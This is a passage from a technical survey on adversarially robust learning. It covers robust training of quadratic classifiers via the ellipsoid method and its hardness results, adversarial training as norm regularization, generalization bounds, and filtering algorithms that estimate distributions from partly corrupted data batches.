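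The learner's guarantee holds at the full radius when γ = 1, but if γ = 4 and a perfect classifier exists at radius 0.3, the learner is guaranteed to find a good one only at radius 0.075. When δ = 0, the requirement is the usual one for learning from examples, and polynomial-time algorithms meet it for threshold classifiers of any fixed degree.

### Robust training as a convex program

The score g(x) = xᵀQx + qᵀx + r is quadratic in the input but linear in its coefficients, the entries of Q, q and r. A classifier with no robust error on the training data satisfies

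y·g(x + z) > 0 for every training example (x, y) and every z with ‖z‖∞ ≤ δ.

Each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the coefficients, so the solutions form a convex set. (Awasthi and colleagues write an equivalent program with one extra unknown per example.) But there are infinitely many inequalities, and checking whether a given g satisfies them all is NP-hard.

The ellipsoid method can solve such a program without listing the inequalities. It keeps an ellipsoid of coefficient vectors that contains the solutions and tests its centre. If the centre violates an inequality, the solutions all lie on one side of a hyperplane through the centre, and the method encloses that half of the ellipsoid in a smaller one. The method only needs a subroutine that finds a violated inequality, and an attack algorithm with radius factor γ can do this approximately. For a candidate g, the learner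 proceeds as follows.

1. Check that y·g(x) > 0 for every training example. Any failure is a violated inequality with z = 0.
2. Attack g at every training example with radius δ/γ. Each attack returns a perturbation ẑ with ‖ẑ‖∞ ≤ δ.
3. If y·g(x + ẑ) ≤ 0 for some example, pass that inequality to the ellipsoid method and test the next centre.
4. If every attack fails, return g.

Step 3 never removes a perfect classifier, because ẑ lies within radius δ and a perfect classifier satisfies every inequality at that radius. In step 4, the failed attacks certify that g is robust at radius δ/γ on all the training data.

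For example, suppose the scores have the form ax₁x₂ − c and one training example is the origin, with label −1. With δ = 0.3 and γ = 2, the learner attacks the earlier classifier x₁x₂ − 0.04 at radius 0.15, and the attack may return either (0.3, 0.3) or (0.15, 0.15). If it returns (0.3, 0.3), the classifier's answer flips, so the learner adds the inequality 0.09a < c and rejects the candidate. If it returns (0.15, 0.15), the answer doesn't flip, and the learner accepts a classifier that is robust at radius 0.15 but not at 0.3.

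A randomised attack may miss a violation. If the ellipsoid method takes at most T rounds on m examples, limiting each attack's failure probability to η/(mT) keeps the probability that any attack fails to at most η. T depends on the volume of the solution set, and Awasthi and colleagues assume a polynomial bound on it.

The learner also needs enough examples for success on the training data to carry over to new inputs. Awasthi and colleagues use a number proportional to (Δ + log(1/η))/ε², where Δ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings a class can produce. They treat a quadratic classifier as a linear one with more coordinates and apply a theorem about linear classifiers. But the perturbed versions of an input form a curved set in those coordinates, and its shape depends on the input, so applying the theorem needs more justification. General bounds for classes defined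 by polynomial inequalities still show that a polynomial number of examples is enough, though that number may be much larger.

Even the smaller number is impractical for images. A quadratic in the 784 pixels of an MNIST image has 308,505 coefficients. With Δ = 308,505, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 10 percentage points between training and test error only with about 5.5 billion or more training examples, and MNIST has 60,000.

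### Linear classifiers, quadratics and networks

The method works for any class of threshold classifiers that meets three conditions. First, adding two scores, multiplying a score by a number, or adding a constant to a score must give another score in the class. Second, shifting a score's input must also give a score in the class. Third, an attack algorithm with radius factor γ must exist for these scores.

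Linear classifiers meet all three conditions with γ = 1, and they do not even need the ellipsoid method. The worst perturbation lowers y(b·x + c) by exactly δ‖b‖₁, so robust training means finding b and c with

y(b·x + c) > δ‖b‖₁ for every training example.

Introducing n extra unknowns that bound the absolute values |bᵢ| turns this into an ordinary linear program.

For degree-2 threshold classifiers, the semidefinite attack gives γ of order √log n. With the random-sign rounding described earlier, γ is about 4.1 for 784 pixels, so if a perfect classifier exists at radius 0.3, learning is guaranteed to produce a good one at radius 0.073. Awasthi and colleagues note that the theorem also holds for other ℓp norms. Under Euclidean perturbations, degree-2 classifiers have γ = 1 because polynomial-time methods can maximise a quadratic over a Euclidean ball.

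Two-layer ReLU networks do not fit this framework, for two reasons. First, the acceptable weights do not form a convex set. For example, the network relu(x) + relu(−x) computes |x|, with incoming weights 1 and −1. Swapping the two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, but averaging the original and swapped weights makes both incoming weights zero, so the network outputs 0 everywhere. Second, by the zonotope argument, no attack with a finite radius factor can work for all such networks unless P = NP. Fixing the hidden units and training only the output weights makes the set of acceptable weights convex, but the hardness result still applies.

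### From hard checking to hard learning

Checking whether a quadratic classifier is robust at a given input is as hard as the general quadratic problem, but this does not by itself make learning hard. If the data consist of a single labelled input, a classifier that always returns that label is robust, and a learner can output it without solving a quadratic problem. A proof that learning is hard needs data that rule out classifiers that are this easy to find.

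Awasthi and colleagues start from a quadratic p(x) = xᵀAx with zero diagonal, for which it is hard to tell whether the maximum over signs is below s or above Fs. They add an input coordinate t and choose O(n²) labelled points for which the intended classifier is the sign of p(x) − t. Points on the t-axis and far out along each coordinate axis keep unwanted terms, such as squares, small. For each pair of coordinates, further points constrain the classifier's entry corresponding to aᵢⱼ. Two of these points set every other x-coordinate to zero and choose xᵢ and xⱼ so that p is about 1 or −1. The label is negative at t = 2 and positive at t = −2, so a classifier with a much larger entry gets one of the two wrong. Doubling xᵢ and xⱼ and setting t = 1 gives a point whose label reveals the sign of aᵢⱼ, which prevents the classifier's entry from being much smaller.

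The decisive point is x = 0, t = 2δ, with label −1 and δ = 1/s. If the maximum of p over signs is below s, then within radius δ, p stays below δ²s = δ and t stays at least δ, so the intended classifier still outputs −1. If the maximum is above Fs, then p reaches ρ²Fδ within radius ρδ. This exceeds 2δ, and so changes the output, unless ρ is at most of order 1/√F. If every correct classifier behaves like the intended one, none is robust beyond a radius of order δ/√F. The hardness factor F for the quadratic problem therefore becomes a factor of √F for the radius.

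They prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the two cases unless NP = RP, where RP is the class of problems that randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve with one-sided error. Under the stronger assumption needed for F to be a power of log n, the limit on γ would also be a power of log n, close to the √log n that the learner achieves.

However, the published proof does not establish this for a factor that grows with n. The data also include the point x = 0, t = −2δ with label +1. For the intended classifier to be robust there, p must stay above −s as well as below s. For any signs x and y,

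yᵀAx = p((x + y)/2) − p((x − y)/2),

so the ∞→1 norm of A would then be below 2s. In the other case the norm is above Fs. The semidefinite relaxation of the Grothendieck problem can tell these cases apart once F exceeds about 3.6, so such instances are not hard.

The proof also needs the classifier's matrix to have nearly the same maximum as A, but the labelled points determine each entry only to within a constant factor. For example, if n is even and every off-diagonal entry is −1, the maximum is n. Changing the entries that link one half of the coordinates to the other from −1 to −1.5 raises the maximum to order n². The square-root relation holds for checking a fixed quadratic without a linear term, but extending it to learning requires a different argument.

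### The theorem for γ = 1

Awasthi and colleagues prove a second theorem with a construction that avoids both problems. The intended classifier is now the sign of t − p(x). They draw random points x far from the origin, so that (x, p(x)) lies on the boundary between the two answers. Around each boundary point they place one positive and one negative example, positioned so that their balls of radius δ touch only at that point. A classifier that is robust at both examples must have score zero where the balls touch. (This requires counting only perturbations strictly smaller than δ, because the two closed balls share a corner.)

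More than (n + 1)² such pairs determine a quadratic score up to a constant multiple, so the intended classifier is the only candidate. One more positive example, at x = 0 and t = δ²s + δ, tests whether the maximum of p over signs is below s.

Repeating examples makes the result hold even for learners that are allowed many errors. The data contain n³ copies of the last example and n³ pairs, for a total of 3n³ examples. If the fraction of examples on which a classifier fails is below 1/3 by some fixed margin, the classifier must succeed on at least one copy and, for large n, on both examples in more than (n + 1)² pairs. The theorem is stated for error levels below 1/4. For any such level, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish data for which some degree-2 classifier has δ-robust error zero from data for which every degree-2 classifier has δ-robust error above the chosen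 level.

Both theorems are about deciding whether a robust classifier exists. In the second construction, finding the right classifier is easy, because the pairs reveal the boundary points and solving linear equations then gives p, but deciding whether that classifier is robust at the last example is hard. Awasthi and colleagues describe their first bound as a limit on algorithms that either output a robust classifier or declare failure. The ellipsoid learner is such an algorithm because it either certifies its output on the training data or shrinks the ellipsoid until no solution can remain. Their definition of robust learning does not require an algorithm to recognise failure, so neither construction rules out a learner that meets the definition with γ = 1.

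The results also apply only to learners that output a degree-2 classifier, and a learner that can output other kinds of classifier might do better. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues used cryptography to construct a task that is robustly learnable from polynomially many examples but not in polynomial time. Their task is artificial, so the same may not hold for natural classes.

The positive result depends on the assumption that a perfect classifier exists. If the balls around two training examples with different labels overlap, the convex program has no solution. Awasthi and colleagues leave open whether efficient learning is possible without this assumption.

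### Adversarial training and matrix norms

The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which means training it on inputs perturbed by an attack. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) connects this to the p→q norm of J, the Jacobian of the class scores at an input.

Let f(x) be the vector of class scores. As long as no hidden unit switches on or off, f(x + z) − f(x) = Jz, so a perturbation with ‖z‖ₚ ≤ δ changes the scores by at most δ‖J‖ₚ→q in the q-norm. Adding this bound to the training loss penalises the network's sensitivity at each training example, rather than its largest sensitivity over all inputs.

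The theorem of Roth and colleagues is about algorithms rather than exact maxima. They show that when p and q are each 1, 2 or ∞, gradient-based adversarial training becomes equivalent to penalising the result of a power iteration for the p→q norm. The equivalence requires the ball to lie within one linear region of the network, the attack's step size to tend to infinity, and the attack to maximise the q-norm of the change in scores. In standard adversarial training, the attack maximises cross-entropy instead.

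The distinction matters for ℓ∞ perturbations, because the iteration can stop at a value far below the ∞→1 norm, as an earlier example showed. Adversarial training would then penalise too small a number. The semidefinite relaxation would give an upper bound on the norm, but it would require solving a program for every example at every training step.

Roth and colleagues tested the connection on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a seven-layer convolutional network and a larger residual network. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, a penalty on the largest singular value of each layer, and a penalty on the largest singular value of the Jacobian at each training input. They tuned the penalties so that the regularised networks matched the adversarially trained one in accuracy on unperturbed images.

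The Jacobian penalty and adversarial training gave equal accuracy under attack across a range of perturbation sizes. The attacks used 10 steps, and Roth and colleagues report that longer attacks did not change their conclusions. Both training methods greatly reduced the singular values of the Jacobian, measured at 200 test images and their perturbed versions. The layer-by-layer penalty had almost no effect on the singular values and improved robustness only a little. This agrees with the earlier MNIST results, in which a spectral-norm penalty gave much weaker robustness than the semidefinite penalty.

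The networks trained with either successful method also stayed nearly linear up to the perturbation size used in training, so the theorem's first condition held approximately. The evidence for ℓ∞ perturbations is weaker. The main comparison penalized the largest singular value, which power iteration normally finds easily.

### From training data to new inputs

A network that resists attacks on its training images can still fail when new images are attacked. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD whose accuracy under attack was about 96% on the training images and 47% on test images.

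They analyse this gap with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random signs on the training data. For m examples xᵢ, it is the average, over random signs σᵢ, of the maximum of (1/m) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) over functions h in the class. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss on new inputs exceeds the training loss by at most twice this complexity, plus a term of order 1/√m.

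For linear classifiers, the effect of perturbations is easy to calculate. An attack reduces the score in favour of the correct class from y(w·x) to y(w·x) − δ‖w‖₁. The new term is the same for every example, so in the average it multiplies the sum of the random signs, which is typically of size √m. If the weights satisfy ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, then ‖w‖₁ can be as large as Wn^(1−1/p). Perturbations therefore add at most

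δW·n^(1−1/p)/√m

to the complexity. Yin and colleagues also prove that the total complexity is at least a constant fraction of this amount and never below the complexity without perturbations.

The added term grows like √n, a factor of 28 for MNIST, when the Euclidean norm of the weights is bounded, but it does not depend on n when their ℓ1 norm is bounded. For networks in which the product of the layers' largest singular values is bounded, Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the complexity that also contains δ√(n/m).

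To obtain an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer, they replace the worst-case loss with a loss based on the semidefinite gradient bound of Raghunathan and colleagues. That bound depends on the weights but not on the input, so its contribution again multiplies the sum of the random signs. Let b₁ limit the sum of the absolute values of the first-layer weights, let b₂ limit the sum of the Euclidean norms of the output weight vectors, one for each class, and let κ be the margin by which the certified score must favour the correct class. Perturbations then contribute

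2δb₁b₂/(κ√m)

to the bound on the robust test error.

The number of inputs does not appear in this expression, but b₁ usually grows with the size of the network. With 784 inputs, 500 hidden units and first-layer weights of average size 0.05, b₁ must be at least 19,600. For δ = 0.1, b₂ = 10 and 60,000 examples, the term is 160/κ, so the bound is uninformative unless κ exceeds 160.

The theorem bounds the robust test error by a training loss that uses the semidefinite bound. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) points out that this loss can be much higher than the robust training error, so the theorem does not bound the gap between robust training and test error observed on CIFAR-10.

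In experiments on MNIST, Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on random samples of 1,000 images, with 10 runs for each setting. Stronger ℓ1 penalties reduced the gap between robust training and test error. The penalties had the same effect on a four-layer network trained on the full training set and attacked with PGD. A smaller gap does not necessarily mean a lower test error, because a penalty can also raise the training error.

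They also rescaled the images to 196 and 3,136 pixels, keeping each image's Euclidean norm unchanged, and the gap grew with the number of pixels. In the largest version, each original pixel became four pixels with half its value. The same δ was therefore twice as large relative to the pixel values, so a stronger attack may explain part of the increase.

### Robust low-dimensional representations

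Another approach is to train the classifier on a representation of the input that is less sensitive to perturbations. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) looks for an orthogonal projection Π onto a low-dimensional subspace that preserves the data well and has a small ∞→2 norm. A perturbation z with ‖z‖∞ ≤ δ moves the projected input by a Euclidean distance of at most δ‖Π‖∞→2. If a classifier on Πx is robust to Euclidean changes of size R, then the full classifier, which first projects x, is robust at ℓ∞ radius R/‖Π‖∞→2.

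The semidefinite relaxation bounds the ∞→2 norm of Π within a factor of 1.253, as it does for any matrix. Since Π is a projection, ‖Πz‖₂² = zᵀΠz. For random signs z, the average of zᵀΠz is r, the rank of Π, so the norm is at least √r. It is at most √n, the value when Π leaves every input unchanged. With 784 pixels and a projection onto 100 dimensions, the norm lies between 10 and 28, so the projection can increase the certified radius by a factor of at most 2.8 for a given R.

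Projections onto sparse directions have smaller ∞→2 norms. If Π projects onto a single unit vector v, this norm is ‖v‖₁, which is 1 when v has one nonzero coordinate and √n when all its coordinates have the same size. Ordinary principal component analysis chooses the projection that loses the least of the data, without accounting for this norm.

Finding the best robust projection is NP-hard, but *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* gives polynomial-time algorithms that relax the requirements on rank, error and norm. Suppose a projection of rank r meets a given limit on the norm. For any θ between 0 and 1, the algorithms find a projection of rank at most r(1 + O(1/θ)) whose squared error is at most 1 + θ times that of the original projection. Its norm may exceed the limit by a factor of order 1/√θ. Some excess is unavoidable for perturbations measured in any ℓq norm with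 q above 2, including ℓ∞, because the q→2 norm is hard to approximate even for projections.

Much like the robust learner for quadratics, these algorithms use the ellipsoid method and solve a semidefinite program to find violated constraints. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020) describes this as impractical and uses a standard heuristic for sparse principal component analysis instead. The heuristic is not guaranteed to find a good projection, so a separate procedure certifies the result.

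## Learning when part of the training data is corrupted

A second kind of adversary corrupts the training data rather than the test inputs. This adversary sees all the genuine data, knows the learning algorithm, and controls a fraction ε of the training set. The learner is not told which points are genuine.

If the adversary can corrupt individual samples, some error is unavoidable however much data the learner has. Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, give an example with two symbols. Either the source always produces the first symbol, or it produces the second with probability ε. In the first case, an adversary that controls a fraction ε of the data can fill that fraction with the second symbol, which makes the data look like uncorrupted data from the second case. The two distributions are 2ε apart in ℓ1 distance, the sum of the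 absolute differences between their probabilities, so any estimate is wrong by at least ε in one of the cases.

### Filtering

In high dimensions, corrupted points need not be further from the mean than genuine ones, so discarding distant points is not enough. But corrupted points can shift the mean far only if they lie in roughly the same direction from it, which increases the variance in that direction. Suppose a fraction ε of the points lie at distance a from the genuine mean along a direction v. They shift the mean by εa and add ε(1 − ε)a² to the variance along v. If the added variance is at most V, the mean shifts by at most √(εV/(1 − ε)).

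Filtering uses this relation. One version works as follows.

1. Give every point the same weight.
2. Find the direction v in which the weighted data vary suspiciously much.
3. If the excess is below a threshold, return the weighted mean.
4. Otherwise, let τᵢ be the squared distance of point i from the weighted mean along v. Multiply the weight of point i by 1 − τᵢ/τ_max, where τ_max is the largest score among points that still have weight, and return to step 2.

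Step 4 reduces each point's current weight wᵢ by an amount proportional to wᵢτᵢ, where τᵢ is the point's score. If the corrupted points account for more than half the total of wᵢτᵢ, they lose more weight in total than the genuine points do. Each round, the point with the largest score loses all its weight, so the procedure stops after at most as many rounds as there are points.

Chen, Li and Moitra (2020), in *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches*, divide the proof that a filter works into three parts. First, a large enough genuine sample must behave regularly in every direction. Second, if the excess is small, the mean must be accurate. Third, if the excess is large, the next round must remove more corrupted weight than genuine weight.

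### From the error measure to a cube of directions

The error measure determines which directions the filter has to search. The Euclidean length of an error vector is its largest inner product with a unit vector, so for Euclidean error the filter searches the unit sphere. The variance of the data along a unit vector v is vᵀΣv, where Σ is the covariance matrix, and its maximum over the sphere is the largest eigenvalue of Σ.

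The ℓ1 norm of an error vector is its largest inner product with a vector of signs, so the filter now has to maximise vᵀΣv over sign vectors v. Since Σ is positive semidefinite, this is the little Grothendieck problem, and its semidefinite relaxation approximates the maximum within a factor of π/2.

Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, prove a theorem that covers both cases. Suppose the genuine points have variance at most σ² along every direction in the relevant set, and a relaxation approximates the largest variance within a factor κ. For ε up to ¼, a polynomial-time algorithm estimates the mean with error of order σ√(κε). The theorem applies to every ℓp norm with p between 1 and 2, because a result of Nesterov gives a constant κ for all of them. Steinhardt and colleagues describe their method as the first efficient one for any ℓp norm other than the Euclidean. The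 method approximates each point by an average of many others and reduces the weights of points that are approximated badly. At most a quarter of the total weight removed comes from genuine points.

The paper is named after resilience, a condition that is sufficient for estimating the mean of the genuine data if computing time does not matter. A set is resilient if deleting any small fraction of its points moves its mean by at most σ. Assuming the genuine set is resilient, the learner searches for any resilient subset containing a fraction 1 − ε of the data, which takes exponential time, and returns its mean. This subset and the genuine set each omit at most a fraction ε of the data, so they share at least a fraction 1 − 2ε. Both means are within σ of the mean of the shared points, and hence within 2σ of each other.

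When corrupted points are in the majority, the adversary can add shifted copies of the genuine data, and no algorithm can identify the genuine copy. If a fraction α of the points is genuine and 1 < p ≤ 2, an algorithm by Steinhardt and colleagues still has probability at least proportional to α of returning an estimate with error of order σ√κ/(α√(p − 1)).

### Learning from untrusted batches

Data often arrive in batches from many sources, such as sensors or users, and a dishonest source corrupts its whole batch. In 2017, Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant formulated the problem of estimating a distribution p over an alphabet of size n, with small ℓ1 error, from N batches of k samples each. In at least a fraction 1 − ε of the batches, all the samples are drawn independently from p. An adversary chooses the contents of the other batches after seeing the genuine ones.

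Qiao and Valiant proved that the error can be as large as ε/√(2k) no matter how many batches there are. With ε = 0.1 and k = 1,000, this limit is 0.0022, compared with 0.1 for samples corrupted individually. Batches help because ordinary sampling noise in a batch is of order 1/√k for a fixed set of symbols, so a corrupted batch that differs from p by much more than that looks suspicious.

Checking each batch separately does not work for large alphabets. If p is uniform over 10,000 symbols, a genuine batch of 100 samples contains at most 100 different symbols, so its ℓ1 distance from p is at least 1.98, and the largest possible distance is 2. The filter must instead compare many batches on the same set of symbols. If p(S) is the probability of a set S, then

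‖p − q‖₁ = 2 max |p(S) − q(S)| over all sets S.

There are 2ⁿ sets, each corresponding to a vector of zeros and ones, so the directions again form a cube.

Steinhardt and colleagues' theorem gives an error of order √(ε/k), up to logarithmic factors, which is much larger than the lower limit when ε is small. Their filter uses only an upper bound of order 1/k on the genuine variance, so an adversary can add a comparable amount of variance without being detected. Substituting V = 1/k into the relation between variance and mean gives this error.

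Jain and Orlitsky use the fact that sampling determines the genuine variance. In a genuine batch, the share of samples falling in S has variance p(S)(1 − p(S))/k. Let Xᵢ(S) be this share in batch i, and let p̄(S) be its average over the remaining batches. Their filter looks for a set S with a large value of

F(S) = (average of (Xᵢ(S) − p̄(S))²) − p̄(S)(1 − p̄(S))/k.

The adversary also affects p̄(S), but changing it by r changes the second term by at most r/k. For genuine data, F(S) stays within order ε log(1/ε)/k even after the filter deletes a small fraction of the batches. Substituting this bound for V gives an error of order ε√(log(1/ε)/k), which is close to the lower limit.

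Subtracting the sampling variance also changes the optimisation problem. Let D be the observed covariance of the batches minus the covariance expected from sampling alone. F(S) is the sum of the entries of D whose row and column are both in S. D can have negative eigenvalues, so the factor π/2 no longer applies.

### The cut norm

The cut norm of a matrix A, written ‖A‖cut, is the largest |A(S, T)|, where A(S, T) is the sum of the entries in rows S and columns T. For sign vectors x and y, xᵀAy adds two sums of this form and subtracts two others, so ‖A‖∞→1 ≤ 4‖A‖cut.

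Equality holds when every row and column of A sums to zero. If we write the indicator of S as (**1** + x)/2 and that of T as (**1** + y)/2, all terms containing **1** vanish, which leaves A(S, T) = ¼xᵀAy. Khot and Naor reduce every other matrix to this case by adding one row and one column that make the sums zero, which does not change the cut norm. Approximating the cut norm is therefore equivalent to the Grothendieck problem.

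The matrix D needs no extra row or column, because the shares in each batch add up to 1 and its rows and columns already sum to zero. Alon and Naor's algorithm finds sets S and T for which |D(S, T)| is at least 0.56 times the cut norm. The filter, however, needs a single set. Jain and Orlitsky apply the factor 0.56 to a single set without explaining this step, but the identity

2D(S, T) = F(S ∪ T) + F(S ∩ T) − F(S∖T) − F(T∖S)

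fills the gap with a smaller constant. At least one of the four sets on the right has |F| no smaller than half of |D(S, T)|. Trying all four therefore gives a set with |F| at least 0.28 times the largest possible value.

This factor is constant, while the gap for the general quadratic problem, which also has one group of unknowns, is logarithmic. They differ because the filter searches for the largest absolute value of F(S), so a very negative F(S) counts too.

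### One filtering step with numbers

Suppose five batches contain 100 samples each from the symbols a, b and c, and the adversary controls the fifth.

| Batch | a | b | c | Squared deviation for b | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 2 | 44 | 16 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 44 | 2 | 54 | 16 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 52 | 6 | 42 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 42 | 6 | 52 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 5 (corrupted) | 43 | 14 | 43 | 64 | 0 |
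| Average | 47 | 6 | 47 | | |

A set and its complement have the same variance, so there are only three sets to check. The observed variances, in squared counts, are 24.8 for a and c, and 19.2 for b. A filter that chose only by largest variance would pick a or c, where nothing is wrong. Sampling alone should give about 47 × 53/100 = 24.9 for a and c, and 6 × 94/100 = 5.6 for b. The excess is therefore −0.1 for a and c, and 13.6 for b. In this example, the cut norm of D is also 13.6, and its ∞→1 norm is four times that.

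The filter scores the batches on b. Each starts with weight 0.2, and the largest score is 64, so the first two batches keep three quarters of their weight and the corrupted batch loses all of it. This removes a total weight of 0.1 from genuine batches and 0.2 from the corrupted one. The estimated probability of b falls from 6% to 4.3%, close to the genuine batches' average of 4%. The estimate's ℓ1 distance from that average falls from 0.040 to 0.006. In the next round the largest excess is 1.0, so a filter with a threshold of 2 would stop.

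### Why a constant factor is enough

Jain and Orlitsky delete whole batches at random instead of reducing their weights. A batch's corruption score for S is zero if its share is close to the median share, and otherwise it is the squared distance from the median. Let h = ε ln(6e/ε)/k. With high probability, the scores of all the genuine batches add up to at most Nh for every S. (Some of the paper's formulas omit a division by N, which is restored below.)

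Suppose the search always returns a set S* with |F(S*)| at least c times the largest possible value.

1. If |F(S*)| exceeds 75h, the filter acts on S*. The lemmas in the paper show that F never falls below about −57h, so F(S*) must be positive. They also show that the total corruption score for S* must exceed 20Nh.
2. The filter deletes batches with probability proportional to their scores until the total falls below 20Nh. Genuine batches contribute at most Nh, so each deleted batch is corrupted with probability at least 95%. It does not matter whether another set has an even larger excess.
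3. Each such round deletes at least one batch, so there are at most N rounds.
4. If |F(S*)| is at most 75h, the filter stops. No set can then have |F| above 75h/c, because the search would have returned a set with |F| above 75h.
5. This limit on the excess bounds the error for every set. The error grows with the square root of the excess, so an inexact search increases the main term by a factor of at most about 1/√c.

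With c = 0.56, the paper's lemmas give an error of at most 93ε√(ln(6e/ε)/k), whose constant Jain and Orlitsky round up to 100. With c = 0.28, the constant becomes about 111. A factor of order log n would still let the filter make progress, but the error bound would grow with the size of the alphabet.

An attack on a classifier can fail if its search is inexact, because the constant in the score may outweigh the quadratic value that the attack reaches. The filter, by contrast, compares F with a threshold known in advance and can repeat the search after each deletion.

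Chen and colleagues show that the filter can skip rounding and use the relaxation's optimal positive semidefinite matrix M directly. Batch i gets the score (Xᵢ − p̄)ᵀM(Xᵢ − p̄), where Xᵢ and p̄ are the vectors of symbol frequencies. This score is a weighted sum of squared deviations along several directions. The proof is harder because genuine batches must behave regularly for every allowed M, rather than only for every set.

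### Error, batches and running time

Jain and Orlitsky's algorithm runs in polynomial time for ε up to 0.4 and needs on the order of n/(ε² log(1/ε)) batches. This number grows with n because the genuine batches have to behave regularly on all 2ⁿ sets at once. If each genuine batch comes from its own distribution within ℓ1 distance η of p, the error increases by order η.

The proved bound has a large constant, 100. With enough batches, averaging all of them without filtering gives an error of at most 2ε. For ε = 0.1, the proved bound improves on this only when each batch has more than about 12,700 samples.

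The algorithm did much better in experiments on synthetic data. Jain and Orlitsky compared it with a plain average and with an oracle given the list of corrupted batches. They used batches of 1,000 samples in most tests and set the algorithm's parameters by simulation. Even with 40% of the batches corrupted, the algorithm's error was close to the oracle's and far below that of the plain average, and it ran in a fraction of a second on a laptop. They report the worst result over adversarial distributions at various distances from p, but a more elaborate adversary might do more damage.

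The learner needs fewer batches when p has a simple shape. If the symbols are ordered and p consists of s pieces, each a polynomial of degree at most d, the learner only has to check unions of a limited number of intervals, which correspond to sign vectors with few sign changes. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) uses this restriction in a hierarchy of semidefinite programs that runs in quasipolynomial time. Chen and colleagues reduce this to polynomial time with a single relaxation, which uses the fact that such sign vectors have few nonzero coefficients in the Haar wavelet basis. This basis describes a sequence through differences between neighbouring blocks.

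*A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) removes the dependence on the alphabet size, so the method also works for distributions on the real line. The paper applies the same approach to classifiers that output +1 on a union of intervals, and obtains the first robust classification results for corrupted batches.

The table gives orders of magnitude and omits some logarithmic factors. The last two rows assume that p has s polynomial pieces of degree d ≥ 1.

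| Method | Error | Batches | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and Valiant | ε/√k | (n + k)/ε² | Exponential in n |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | √(ε/k) | Not compared here | Polynomial |
| Jain and Orlitsky, 2019 | ε√(log(1/ε)/k) | n/ε² | Polynomial |
| Chen and colleagues | ε√(log(1/ε)/k) | s²d² log³ n/ε² | Polynomial |
| Jain and Orlitsky, 2020 | ε√(log(1/ε)/k) | sd√k/ε³ | Polynomial |

The remaining gap to the lower limit is a factor of order √log(1/ε), and √ln(1/ε) is only about 2.1 for ε = 0.01. Chen and colleagues think it plausible that no polynomial-time algorithm can close this gap, because there is evidence for a similar gap in estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution.

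### Corrupted data and perturbed inputs

For corrupted batches, a polynomial-time algorithm comes within a slowly growing factor of the best error any algorithm could achieve. By contrast, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a finite radius factor for test-time attacks on all two-layer ReLU networks unless P = NP. The filter for corrupted batches avoids this obstacle because the error on each set of symbols is linear in the estimate, and the suspicious variance is exactly a quadratic form. A ReLU network's score has no such exact form without subtracted absolute values.

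Unlike a certificate for a single input, the guarantee requires the genuine batches to be independent draws from nearly the same distribution, and the learner needs an upper bound on ε. If honest users differ widely, the filter may treat their differences as corruption. The theorems cover only means, distributions and simple interval classifiers, so they do not guarantee that a neural network trained on the filtered data will be accurate or resist perturbations of its inputs.
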